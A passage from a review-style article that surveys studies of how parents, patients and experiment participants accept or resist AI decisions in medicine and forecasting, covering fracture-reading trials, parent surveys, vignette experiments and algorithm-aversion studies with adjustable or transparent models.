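| Median stay in the department | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect on revisions runs from a 63% reduction to a 19% increase. Only nine children had their treatment changed, eight of them on days without AI. The alternation of days was also imperfect, because server failures took the system offline on about 16 days, which the researchers counted as days without AI. Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a trial large enough to settle the question would be worth running in a hospital like theirs, where specialists already catch most errors.

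650 families answered four questions about AI while they waited. Most (82%) were positive about it as a tool to support doctors, and 64% thought it could improve their child's care, yet 61% felt anxious about AI in medicine. If the same families answered both questions, at least 43% were positive and anxious at once. These views may be consistent, because the positive answers were about a tool that doctors use, while "AI in medicine" could mean almost anything.

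Only 13% of respondents thought AI could replace physicians in the medium term. Deffaa and colleagues treat this as the share who support full automation, but a parent could predict that AI will replace physicians and still oppose it.

The clinical results make the parents' preference for supervision look reasonable, though not obviously right. Measured against the specialists' readings, the AI was 95.1% accurate, while junior doctors were 91.1% accurate without it and 93.9% with it. Deffaa and colleagues consider 95.1% too low for an AI to work alone, given the harm a missed fracture can do to a child. But on half the nights the hospital already relied on less accurate readers, which was acceptable because specialists checked their work the next morning. A fair test would let the AI decide at night and have specialists check its decisions in the same way, but nobody has run one. The figures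 also come from partly different sets of children, so the small gap between the AI and the doctors who used it is weak evidence that the AI alone is more accurate.

### Believing in the AI and still wanting a doctor

The approval in Leipzig is not unusual. In *A survey of patient acceptability of the use of artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), 82% of carers at a British fracture clinic were also happy for AI to assist doctors or nurses, while 10% were uncomfortable with any use of it.

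Another British survey shows that people can hold this preference for assistance even when they believe the AI is better. *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* (Agarwal, Salami and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 146 adults, conducted between June 2022 and May 2023. Only 40% were parents, and the others included grandparents, aunts, uncles and carers. For children's bone X-rays, 64% thought AI would be more accurate than doctors or nurses. Yet 66% would prefer a doctor or nurse to check the scan "even if AI is better", so at least 30% must have held both views.

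Parents may be reasoning soundly about errors, since two imperfect readers who miss different fractures can do better together than either does alone. They may also care about who answers for a mistake. Three-quarters wanted the hospital to be responsible if an AI working alone got a result wrong, and 71% wanted to be asked for permission before AI was used on their child's scans. The survey can't separate these motives.

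Agarwal and colleagues had asked 171 children and young people the same questions. The adults were more inclined to think AI accurate, but they also felt more strongly that a human should check it, averaging 3.89 out of 5 against the younger group's 3.51. Adults may therefore be stricter on a child's behalf than the child would be, although these adults were not the children's parents, and the two groups differ in other ways besides who bears the risk.

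Some Chinese families also worry about who is responsible if AI misdiagnoses a child. *Parents’ understanding and attitudes toward the application of AI in pediatric healthcare* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed family members of children at a county hospital in Fuzhou between February and April 2025. Of the 200 people recruited, 185 completed the questionnaire, and the results on attitudes cover the 146 who knew that AI had uses in children's healthcare. "AI" mainly meant chatbots such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Asked to choose its main disadvantages, 52% picked inaccuracy and misdiagnosis, and 44.5% picked unclear responsibility for a misdiagnosis. Far fewer chose the lack of human touch (24.6%) or privacy (17.1%).

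Nearly all of the parents (91.1%) said AI would not be able to replace doctors, but 74% had already used it for a child's health. Most (71.2%) considered its information partly accurate, which is a sensible view of a chatbot but doesn't help them decide which parts to believe.

In some of these surveys, parents' answers reflect the questions more than the parents' views. *Parents' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Supported Pediatric Healthcare Services* (Akoglu and Simsek, 2026) surveyed 71 Turkish parents through messaging apps in the winter of 2024–25. The parents scored high on a standard AI anxiety questionnaire, and 60.6% opposed the use of AI in hospitals. But 73.2% would accept AI robots carrying out interventions on children there, so at least a third held both views. Similarly, 70.4% said that AI robots in hospitals increase trust, while 62% said that AI in hospitals lowers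 their own trust.

In their open answers, several parents imagined AI that plays games with a frightened child or distracts him. They may have been picturing something similar when they read "interventions", so this result does not show that parents prefer robots to software. Parents in the study who said they knew enough about AI were more anxious than others, even after adjustment for age and education. Only 14 parents said so, but the finding counts against the hope that information alone will reassure people.

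Caregivers with more education seem more willing to accept AI in a child's care. Berghea, Ionescu and colleagues (2024) found in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Healthcare* that, at specialist children's clinics, 54.5% of caregivers who had finished only high school were averse to AI involvement, compared with 22.2% of those with postgraduate degrees. Errors were the greatest fear, shared by 70.1% of caregivers. They viewed AI positively if a human supervised it and the physician explained it in detail.

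### Double-checking at home

At home, only the parent checks the AI's answers. *AI and Parenting*, from Lurie Children's, a children's hospital in Chicago, reports an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents of children under 18. Of these parents, 81% said they had used AI for parenting tasks, most commonly for health information. The paper's short account of the method omits how the hospital found the parents, so its percentages are a rough guide at best.

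Half of parents say they always double-check AI parenting advice before following it, 41% sometimes do and 9% never do. Parents may overstate how often they check when a children's hospital is asking, and "double-check" could mean calling a paediatrician or just asking the chatbot if it is sure. About a third (31%) have followed AI advice over their own instincts. Of those, 30% did so on a health matter, which is about one in eleven of all parents surveyed.

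A parent can be right to overrule an instinct, because the instinct may be wrong. The survey can't show whether parents can tell good advice from bad, which is what matters.

### Did parents trust ChatGPT more than doctors?

An American experiment comes closer to testing parents' judgement, though headlines have greatly overstated its findings. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) first asked 116 parents what they intended to do about various matters of child health. The parents then read texts on topics such as medication, sleep and diet, some written by an expert and the rest by ChatGPT from prompts that an expert designed and supervised. They rated how moral, trustworthy, expert and accurate the text seemed, and how likely they would be to rely on it.

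Parents rated the two similarly on most of these measures. Where their ratings differed, they found ChatGPT more trustworthy and accurate, and were more willing to rely on its information. The ChatGPT text could also change what parents said they intended to do.

The researchers did not tell parents who had written each text. Lynch (2024) makes this clear in *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*, the University of Kansas's own account of the study, which also says that parents "trust AI more than health care professionals when the author is unknown". The headlines *Parents Trust ChatGPT More Than Doctors, New Study Finds* (VICE) and *Parents are putting more trust into ChatGPT than actual doctors, study finds* (The Independent) leave out that condition, although The Independent mentions the hidden authorship later in its article.

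Parents who don't know that ChatGPT wrote a text are judging the text, not expressing trust in ChatGPT. The study compared text that an expert wrote with text that ChatGPT wrote under an expert's supervision. Parents did not compare a chatbot with their own paediatrician, who knows the child and can answer questions, although the headlines imply that they did. To find out whom parents trust, researchers would have to label the texts and assign the labels at random, so that some parents saw the doctor's words under ChatGPT's name.

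It is also unclear whether each parent rated both kinds of text. Leslie-Miller and colleagues write in their abstract that parents rated text from "either" an expert or ChatGPT, while Lynch writes that they reviewed both. If each parent saw only one kind, the study compared two groups of about 58 people, too few to detect a modest difference, and the finding of "little distinction" would be weaker than it looks.

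The experiment's finding is more worrying than the headline in one respect, because parents could not tell from how a text read whether an expert had written it. According to Lynch, some early versions of the ChatGPT output contained incorrect information, and parents might well have missed an error in equally confident prose. That they might have missed it is an inference, because the study reports no test of whether parents spot errors. Such a test is the natural next experiment, and it matters more for the mother with the inhaler than any rating of trustworthiness.

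The work began just after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so the model is several generations old. Newer models probably write at least as persuasively and make fewer mistakes, which would make trusting them more reasonable and the remaining mistakes harder to notice. The closest later study, *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, had GPT-4o answer 40 questions that caregivers might ask about children's infections, each in four styles (brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic), and asked caregivers to judge the answers. This design can show which style parents find most convincing, but it doesn't compare the chatbot with an expert, so the study isn't a replication.

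### What parents hand over and what they keep

Whether parents rely on AI depends partly on how serious the decision is. In *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, first-time mothers asked ChatGPT routine questions but preferred professionals for anything serious, uncertain or medically complex. In a survey by Agarwal and colleagues, more British adults wanted a human check for suspected cancer (79%) than for bones (66%).

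But the seriousness of a decision can't fully explain parents' reluctance. In the Lurie Children's survey, parents were more hesitant to rely on AI for advice on discipline (50%) than for health information (38%), although bad advice about something like bedtime rarely puts a child in hospital. Discipline depends on knowing the particular child and how the parents want to raise him, and the Turkish parents complained that AI was too general in this way. The Iranian mother, by contrast, wanted to rely on a chatbot during a breathing attack, when the danger would be greatest, because the clinic was still some distance away.

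Parents tend to let AI remind, monitor, explain and suggest, but they keep the judgements that depend on knowing their child, or leave them to a clinician who can examine the child. They are more willing to rely on AI for these judgements when they can't reach a clinician. The evidence comes mostly from small, self-selected samples, but the pattern appears among parents in several countries, with both hospital-run systems and those on a phone.

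Parents can delegate serious decisions even to an AI that only monitors a child or makes suggestions. For the mother who wanted a warning before her child's breathing got worse, the app would save a trip to the city only if she stayed home whenever it gave no warning. On those days she would be relying on it to decide whether her child needed a doctor, which is delegation in the strict sense, and a missed warning would do far more harm than a false one. The same happens when a chatbot tells a parent that a symptom is normal. Parents may sincerely intend to take every serious question to a professional but still let the AI determine which questions are serious.

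Whether this harms children depends on how often the reassurance is wrong, and none of these studies measured that. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the children whose parents stayed at home.

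## Experiments in which people judge decisions made by AI

A survey respondent who says a doctor should decide, rather than an AI, may dislike AI making the decision or may expect it to make more mistakes. Psychologists try to separate these reasons with experiments in which participants judge decisions described in short stories, called vignettes. The vignettes differ only in whether a person, an AI system, or a person advised by an AI makes the decision.

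Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, told participants about Jason, a child with a spinal injury from a car accident. Surgery could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. In one version Dr Jones decides to operate, and in another a computer system called HealthComp does. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the choice. Other stories used the same scale.

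| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Jason's surgery, and he dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Jason's surgery, and he recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants found the machine less acceptable every time, even when Jason recovered. Bigman and Gray conclude that people object to more than bad outcomes. But one successful operation is little evidence of how the machine would do with the next child, so participants could still have worried about mistakes.

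The story in which Jason dies also varied how compassionate the decision-maker was, describing HealthComp as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the doctor as having plenty. This probably didn't matter much, because a story about a drone strike produced a similar gap with such descriptions (1.28 points) and without them (1.12).

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions need a mind that can both think and feel. Participants who thought the decision-maker had less of a mind also found it less acceptable, but this is only a correlation. In a more direct test, the researchers gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it say it had emotions. Participants rated it as slightly more able to feel but no more acceptable as a decision-maker, possibly because they found a machine with feelings unnerving.

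More people accepted the machine as an adviser than as the sole decision-maker. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's surgery, 64 wanted Dr Jones with HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted Dr Jones alone and four wanted HealthComp alone. But the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four later experiments by Myers and Everett in which the 2,604 participants were averse to moral advice from an AI, even when a human adviser gave identical advice.

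### How far accuracy can win people over

People are also reluctant to use AI for ordinary medical care, where there is no moral dilemma. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use care from an AI provider than from a human one and would pay less for it. They resisted AI even when it performed better than the human.

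Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined the three experiments behind that last claim, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. When the AI was more accurate than the human, participants preferred the AI, with average ratings from 4.64 to 5.97. This preference was weaker than their preference for a more accurate human over a less accurate one.

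Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that their claim was only that people resist AI when all else is equal. On this view, people count automation as a drawback and weigh it against a provider's other qualities. The two sides therefore hardly disagree, although Pezzo and Beckstead complained in a further reply that other researchers cite the finding as if accuracy made no difference.

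Pezzo and Beckstead also calculated that accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the provider was human. But that ratio depends on how large an accuracy advantage the experimenters chose to give the AI. A smaller advantage would have made accuracy look less important.

Accuracy may also have little effect unless people compare the options side by side. When Bigman and Gray asked people to choose between a doctor and a machine that both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the machine. When the machine's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it, though 28% still chose the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high. But in another experiment, each participant rated only the doctor or only the machine, and a success rate of 95% made neither significantly more acceptable than one of 75%. Participants had read that doctors average 75%, so they could have worked out that the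 95% machine was better.

A patient in a clinic is usually in the same position as the people who rated only one decision-maker. The clinic offers her an arrangement that includes AI, and she accepts or objects. Even a large advantage in accuracy might not impress her unless someone shows her the two success rates side by side.

### The belief that AI overlooks what is unusual about a patient

Longoni and colleagues attribute resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI provider will take less account than a human of a patient's own characteristics and circumstances. The mother of the boy with asthma would have this worry if she suspected that the app would treat him like any other nine-year-old with an inhaler. Whether the worry is mistaken depends on the system. She would be right if the app had access only to his dispensing record and so missed his night in hospital.

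Several of their experiments support the explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual, and it disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when the AI would treat someone other than the participant.

Despite that last result, parents may be no more willing to accept AI for a child than for themselves. The proposed explanation is that people think of themselves as exceptions and of other patients as average cases, but a mother is likely to think of her son as an exception too. Uniqueness neglect can't easily explain why Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a machine deciding about Jason, who was a stranger to them. They may have had a moral objection that has little to do with whether the machine understands the particular patient.

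The resistance also disappeared when AI only supported a human provider's decision. A summary from NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, describes this remedy instead as an automated provider that offers additional input from a physician. That could mean the AI decides with a doctor on hand, which would give the AI more control. American survey respondents were almost equally comfortable with both arrangements, so the distinction may matter more to the system's designers than to patients.

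### Capability and the need for personal treatment

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, participants preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63).

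These preferences are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.50 in the human's favour means that a randomly chosen rating of the human is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time. With a difference of 0.27 in the AI's favour, the AI's rating is higher about 58% of the time.

In one check in the supplementary materials to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues split the decisions at the median for each condition. Positive numbers below mean that participants preferred AI.

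| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The need for personal treatment seems to make people favor AI less mainly when the AI is capable. When it is less capable, people prefer a human even for impersonal tasks, presumably because they want the job done well. Results also vary a great deal between studies. Even in the top-left cell, Qin and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.26 and +0.66, so the study could easily find that people prefer the human.

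When tasks were sorted by how emotional they were rather than how personal, the meta-analysis found no significant resistance to capable AI in emotional tasks. That fits uniqueness neglect better than the theory that people reject machines for lacking feelings. The meta-analysis isn't independent support for either theory, though, since it includes the experiments by Longoni's team and by Bigman and Gray.

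A larger problem is how Qin and colleagues measured their two conditions. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a group of coders judged how capable AI seems at each task and how much personal treatment the task calls for. The results therefore show that preferences vary between tasks in line with the coders' opinions, but not that a patient who comes to think AI more capable will change her mind. The articles Qin and colleagues included also date from 2022 or earlier, so most participants had probably never talked with a capable chatbot.

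In a later experiment, *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary about decisions in medicine, hiring, car buying and investment. They randomly assigned participants to read about a decision with human involvement or one made by an automated system. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except in investment. This is a partial check on the account of Qin and colleagues, who would expect AI to do best at impersonal, numerical tasks such as investment.

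Buying a car is harder to classify because it depends on personal taste, but also on prices and reliability records, which a computer can compare well. If researchers classify a task only after seeing the result, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

Orbán and Stefkovics also found that a good understanding of AI, low concern about privacy and an open personality softened the negative effect. In the survey of 71 Turkish parents, by contrast, those who said they knew enough about AI were more anxious than the rest. Feeling informed about AI may be quite different from understanding it. Neither study tested whether teaching people about AI changes their views.

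### A scan, a job interview and a dismissal

Most of the British adults in the imaging survey thought AI would be more accurate than doctors or nurses at reading a child's X-ray for a fracture. Two-thirds still wanted a human to check the scan even if AI was better, although the task seems impersonal and should be one of the strongest cases for using AI.

MIT Sloan's article says that diagnosing skin cancer requires personal treatment. Defending the theory by saying the same of X-rays is less natural than supposing that people want two readers, or someone who will answer for a mistake. People who prefer an AI whose work a doctor checks might also prefer the AI alone to the doctor alone. A theory about choosing between a human and an AI explains little about how to combine them.

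Job interviews fit better, at least from the applicant's side. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists them among the situations where people resist AI because they want someone to recognise their circumstances. But MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see CV screening as impersonal while the applicant sees it as very personal, so a single score for each task can't capture how much personal treatment people think it needs. Some applicants may want less personal attention, for example if interviewers have held their age or accent against them. How people rate an AI interviewer in a story also may not show whether real applicants would turn one down.

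Dismissal is the hardest case for the theory. An employee about to lose her job would surely want someone to consider her circumstances, so the theory predicts, probably correctly, that she would resist letting an AI decide. But it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to be more "capable" at dismissing people, because no later test shows whether a company dismissed the right person, whereas a radiologist can reread an X-ray.

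The theory also leaves out self-interest. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge an algorithm that would decide who earned a "Masters" qualification. This qualification gives access to exclusive tasks, which often pay more. Each worker saw a randomly chosen pass or fail, along with error rates that were either similar across demographic groups or very different. Workers who passed thought the algorithm was fairer than those who failed did, and workers' own results affected their judgements more than whether the algorithm was biased.

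A dismissed worker and a colleague who kept her job might therefore disagree about whether the same algorithm is fair, even if they agree about how capable it is. An employer who asked only the remaining staff about its fairness would get a more favorable answer than one who also asked the people dismissed.

Wang and colleagues also found that bias lowered perceived fairness more when the description of how the algorithm was developed was more transparent. This is a good result for anyone who wants people to trust a system as much as it deserves, but a company with a biased algorithm might not win people over by publishing such details.

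### Reasoning that people recognise

The experiments so far mostly vary who decides. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, found that acceptance also depends on features of the AI itself, such as its capability, its role, the scope of its expertise and how human it seems.

In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans about three imaginary kinds of AI that were equally accurate. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its output. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in ways that could feel foreign. The third, a "human-reasoning" AI, also explained itself accurately and approached a problem as a thoughtful, informed person would.

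A clear majority preferred the human-reasoning AI in five of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. For self-driving cars and allocating kidneys for transplant, over half rated each of these as essential or very desirable: truthful explanations, easily understandable explanations, a way to adjust the AI's reasoning, and correction of systematic errors.

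Keswani and colleagues then had participants rank systems that combined these features. For both cars and kidneys, the top three were:

1. human-like reasoning that was easy to understand and that people could modify
2. human-like reasoning that was easy to understand but that nobody could modify
3. foreign reasoning that was easy to understand and that people could modify

Participants wanted to be able to modify the system, but they ranked familiar reasoning higher. The options they liked most were all easy to understand. "Modify" meant changing how the AI reasons in general, so the ranking doesn't measure how much people would value being able to stop or reverse a single decision about a patient.

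The descriptions probably influenced the answers, since few people would choose reasoning that feels "foreign" over that of a "thoughtful, informed person" when accuracy is the same. Developers also can't yet reliably keep the promise that an AI will explain itself accurately. Keswani and colleagues warn that the step-by-step reasoning a language model displays often doesn't match the process that produced its answer.

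Familiar reasoning makes people comfortable with an AI, but it could also make human review less useful. An AI that thinks like a doctor is likely to make a doctor's mistakes, and a doctor who reviews its decisions will have trouble noticing them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a different approach can catch errors that humans miss.

### An AI that speaks for a patient

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent for advance care planning, in which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Each user trains the agent to speak only for them, whereas most medical AI that people complain about treats everyone alike. Fifteen people aged 40 and over trained the agent in workshops and considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each scenario, they decided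 whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart.

Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, or on 65 of 75 decisions if everyone answered for every scenario. By comparison, human representatives get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, according to earlier research that Sim and colleagues cite. But the participants had just told the agent what they wanted, and some of the answers would be easy to guess, because most people presumably want resuscitation during a treatable infection. To show that the agent can predict what a particular person wants, researchers would have to compare it with a guess based on what most people choose, and with a relative who had heard the same preferences.

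The participants imagined that AI could draw out a person's wishes, teach people about the choices ahead, or defend a patient's wishes when relatives disagree. They also imagined it acting as the patient's representative, with a human approving its decisions.

That last arrangement resembles what survey respondents ask for, but by the time the agent is needed, the patient can no longer say that it has misunderstood her. If doctors wrongly withhold resuscitation, nobody can correct the decision afterwards. The arrangement therefore relies heavily on the person who signs off. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust to represent them, so the people who most need the agent may have nobody who knows them well enough to check it.

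### What a story leaves out

In these experiments, the researcher usually tells participants how accurate an AI is. A real patient has to decide whether to believe what the hospital or the company selling the system says about its accuracy. She may also use the system for months and change her mind after it makes a mistake, while someone who reads about Jason makes only one judgement. Paid forecasting tasks are closer to that experience because people can watch an algorithm make errors.

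What people say about AI in an experiment can also differ from what they do. Qin and colleagues found that studies of attitudes gave more favourable results for AI than studies of behaviour. One might expect the opposite from surveys in which people distrust chatbots but use them anyway. Longoni's team did find that people were reluctant to use medical AI in real choices as well as hypothetical ones, so at least some of their objections affect what they do.

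Participants reading a story can also insist on the human, Dr Jones, without having to wait for him, whereas a parent in an Iranian village might have to travel for hours to see a specialist. A choice-based, or conjoint, experiment can include such drawbacks. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out how much of one feature people will give up to get another.

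Longoni and colleagues estimated how much less people value care from an automated provider. But Pezzo and Beckstead point out that the participants did not have enough information to compare the human's accuracy with the computer's. A better study would vary the AI's accuracy, the time a doctor spends reviewing each case and how long the patient has to wait. It could then estimate how many extra missed fractures, or how many extra days of waiting, people would accept in return for a doctor's review.

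## Experiments on seeing errors and being able to change the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five paid forecasting studies in which people decided whether their earnings would depend on an algorithm's forecasts, some after seeing it make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read the application details of real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and estimated each student's percentile among classmates on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and early career success. A statistical model made estimates from the same details.

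The researchers randomly split participants into four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. The second watched the model make 15 forecasts, the third saw both its own results and the model's, and the fourth skipped the practice. Before forecasting ten more students, everyone had to choose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth.

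People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat them. The pattern held when people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task in which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. (In the first airline study, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win, but it was in a larger repeat with 1,036 people.)

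In all four studies that tested this, people became less confident in the model after watching it forecast. Watching a human forecaster make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of those studies. People who had seen the model forecast ended up about equally confident in the model and the human, but most of them still chose the human.

Losing confidence in the model was less clearly a mistake. In the student task, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average. If the students were evenly spread, someone who guessed the 50th percentile every time would be off by about 25, so people who had expected a lot from a "sophisticated" model were right to be disappointed. But participants' own forecasts were off by about 27, and seeing this should have lowered their confidence in themselves at least as much. Rejecting the airline model is harder to excuse, because its forecasts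 were off by only about four places out of 50.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In the same experiments, people who had not seen the model perform tended to choose it, although the term "algorithm aversion" suggests a general dislike. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers often overlook this result, and they found a preference for algorithmic advice in several of their own experiments.

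In one of these, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then received a piece of advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that an algorithm had produced the figure and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

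weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who began at 143 pounds and ended at 152 would score 0.45. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers, asked by Logg and colleagues to predict one of these results, predicted the opposite.

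| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues, weight task |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | An algorithm with themselves or one other person | The same advice under two labels |
| What they can do | Choose one forecaster for every paid estimate | Move as far towards the advice as they like |
| What they have seen | In some groups, the algorithm's errors | No errors |

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's, prefer their own judgement to both, and think less of the algorithm once they see it fail. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people seemed more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves, though this compares separate studies.

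Even the people who liked the algorithm gave its advice too little weight. Averaging one's own guess with a single random person's gives that person's guess a weight of 0.50. The advice here was the average of 415 guesses and was only a pound off, so people should have given it much more weight than 0.50, whichever label it had.

*In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary evidence that people are about equally divided when they simply choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. A single figure for algorithm aversion would hide that split.

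### Being able to change the answer

People who avoid an algorithm because they expect it to make mistakes may accept it if they can fix what look like mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) with 288 people who forecast how 20 real high-school students had done on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5, losing a dollar for each additional 5 percentiles of average error. They knew that a statistical model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

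Most participants had to choose between relying on the model throughout and using only their own forecasts. The researchers randomly varied what changes those who chose the model could make to its forecasts. A second study, with 816 online participants, varied how large the changes could be.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
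| First | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| First | Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

In the first study, giving people limited power to adjust or override the model more than doubled the share who chose it. In the second, nearly as many people chose the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10, even though a 2-percentile change can barely improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. The journal abstract of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes this as a desire for some control rather than greater control.

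People also left much of their freedom to change the forecasts unused. Those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 5 on average, and those who could adjust them by up to 2 changed them by 1.3. According to an early draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only 39% of the people who could replace ten forecasts replaced all ten.

But each participant in the second study saw only one limit. Those who could move forecasts by 2 percentiles were comparing that with having no model, and did not know that others could move them by 10. People offered both limits might well have preferred the larger one. Similarly, in the story of Jason's surgery, the machine's accuracy mattered only when people could compare it with the doctor's.

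The effect may also not be specific to algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues ran a further experiment in which some participants could use a model's forecasts and others could use a past participant's. Both sets of forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the past participant's from 21% to 41%. The two increases were similar, though people were much more willing to rely on the model than on the person.

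In these tasks, people seem to object mainly to giving up their own judgement. They knew the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles but didn't know their own, and may have thought the model would be easy to beat. In a later study, people who chose to use only their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles.

### Accuracy, and confidence after errors

People who could adjust the model made better forecasts than people who could not, but only because more of them used it. Their changes did not generally improve its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues showed this in a third study of 818 people, none of whom could refuse the model in the first round. They randomly assigned participants to accept its forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or change them freely. The model's unaltered forecasts were significantly better than those of people who could change them freely, and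 the forecasts of people with the 10-percentile limit fell in between.

For an employer or hospital, the case for letting staff adjust an algorithm therefore depends on whether they could otherwise ignore it. If they could, a small loss of accuracy from their changes may be worth accepting to get them to use it. If they must use it anyway, being able to adjust it would make them happier but no more accurate, at least in tasks like this one.

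Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some form, usually with adjustments. In the 2015 experiments, where people had to either accept the model whole or reject it, seeing its errors led many to reject it.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
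| The model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
| The model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Their own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so better forecasters may have favoured some of them. It is fairer to compare people who were offered limited adjustment with people who were offered unlimited adjustment instead, because the researchers assigned those options at random. Those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors and were no less satisfied with their method after the first round.

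People who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round also seemed to keep a better opinion of it. About 30% of them later chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept its forecasts. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may exist because people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they weren't reminded how hard the task was. Before anyone received feedback, being able to make changes clearly increased satisfaction, but its effect on confidence was not statistically significant.

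### Seeing how the model works

Participants in the maths-test experiments could change the model's answers but not see how it reached them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested both features together and is the most direct comparison of seeing how a model works with being able to change its answers. Its 280 participants predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The average was 190 bicycles, and participants knew that the model was off by about 80. They could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions.

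The model had a form that people can inspect directly, called a generalised additive model. It begins with a baseline and adds a separate amount for each of the six facts:

predicted rentals = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

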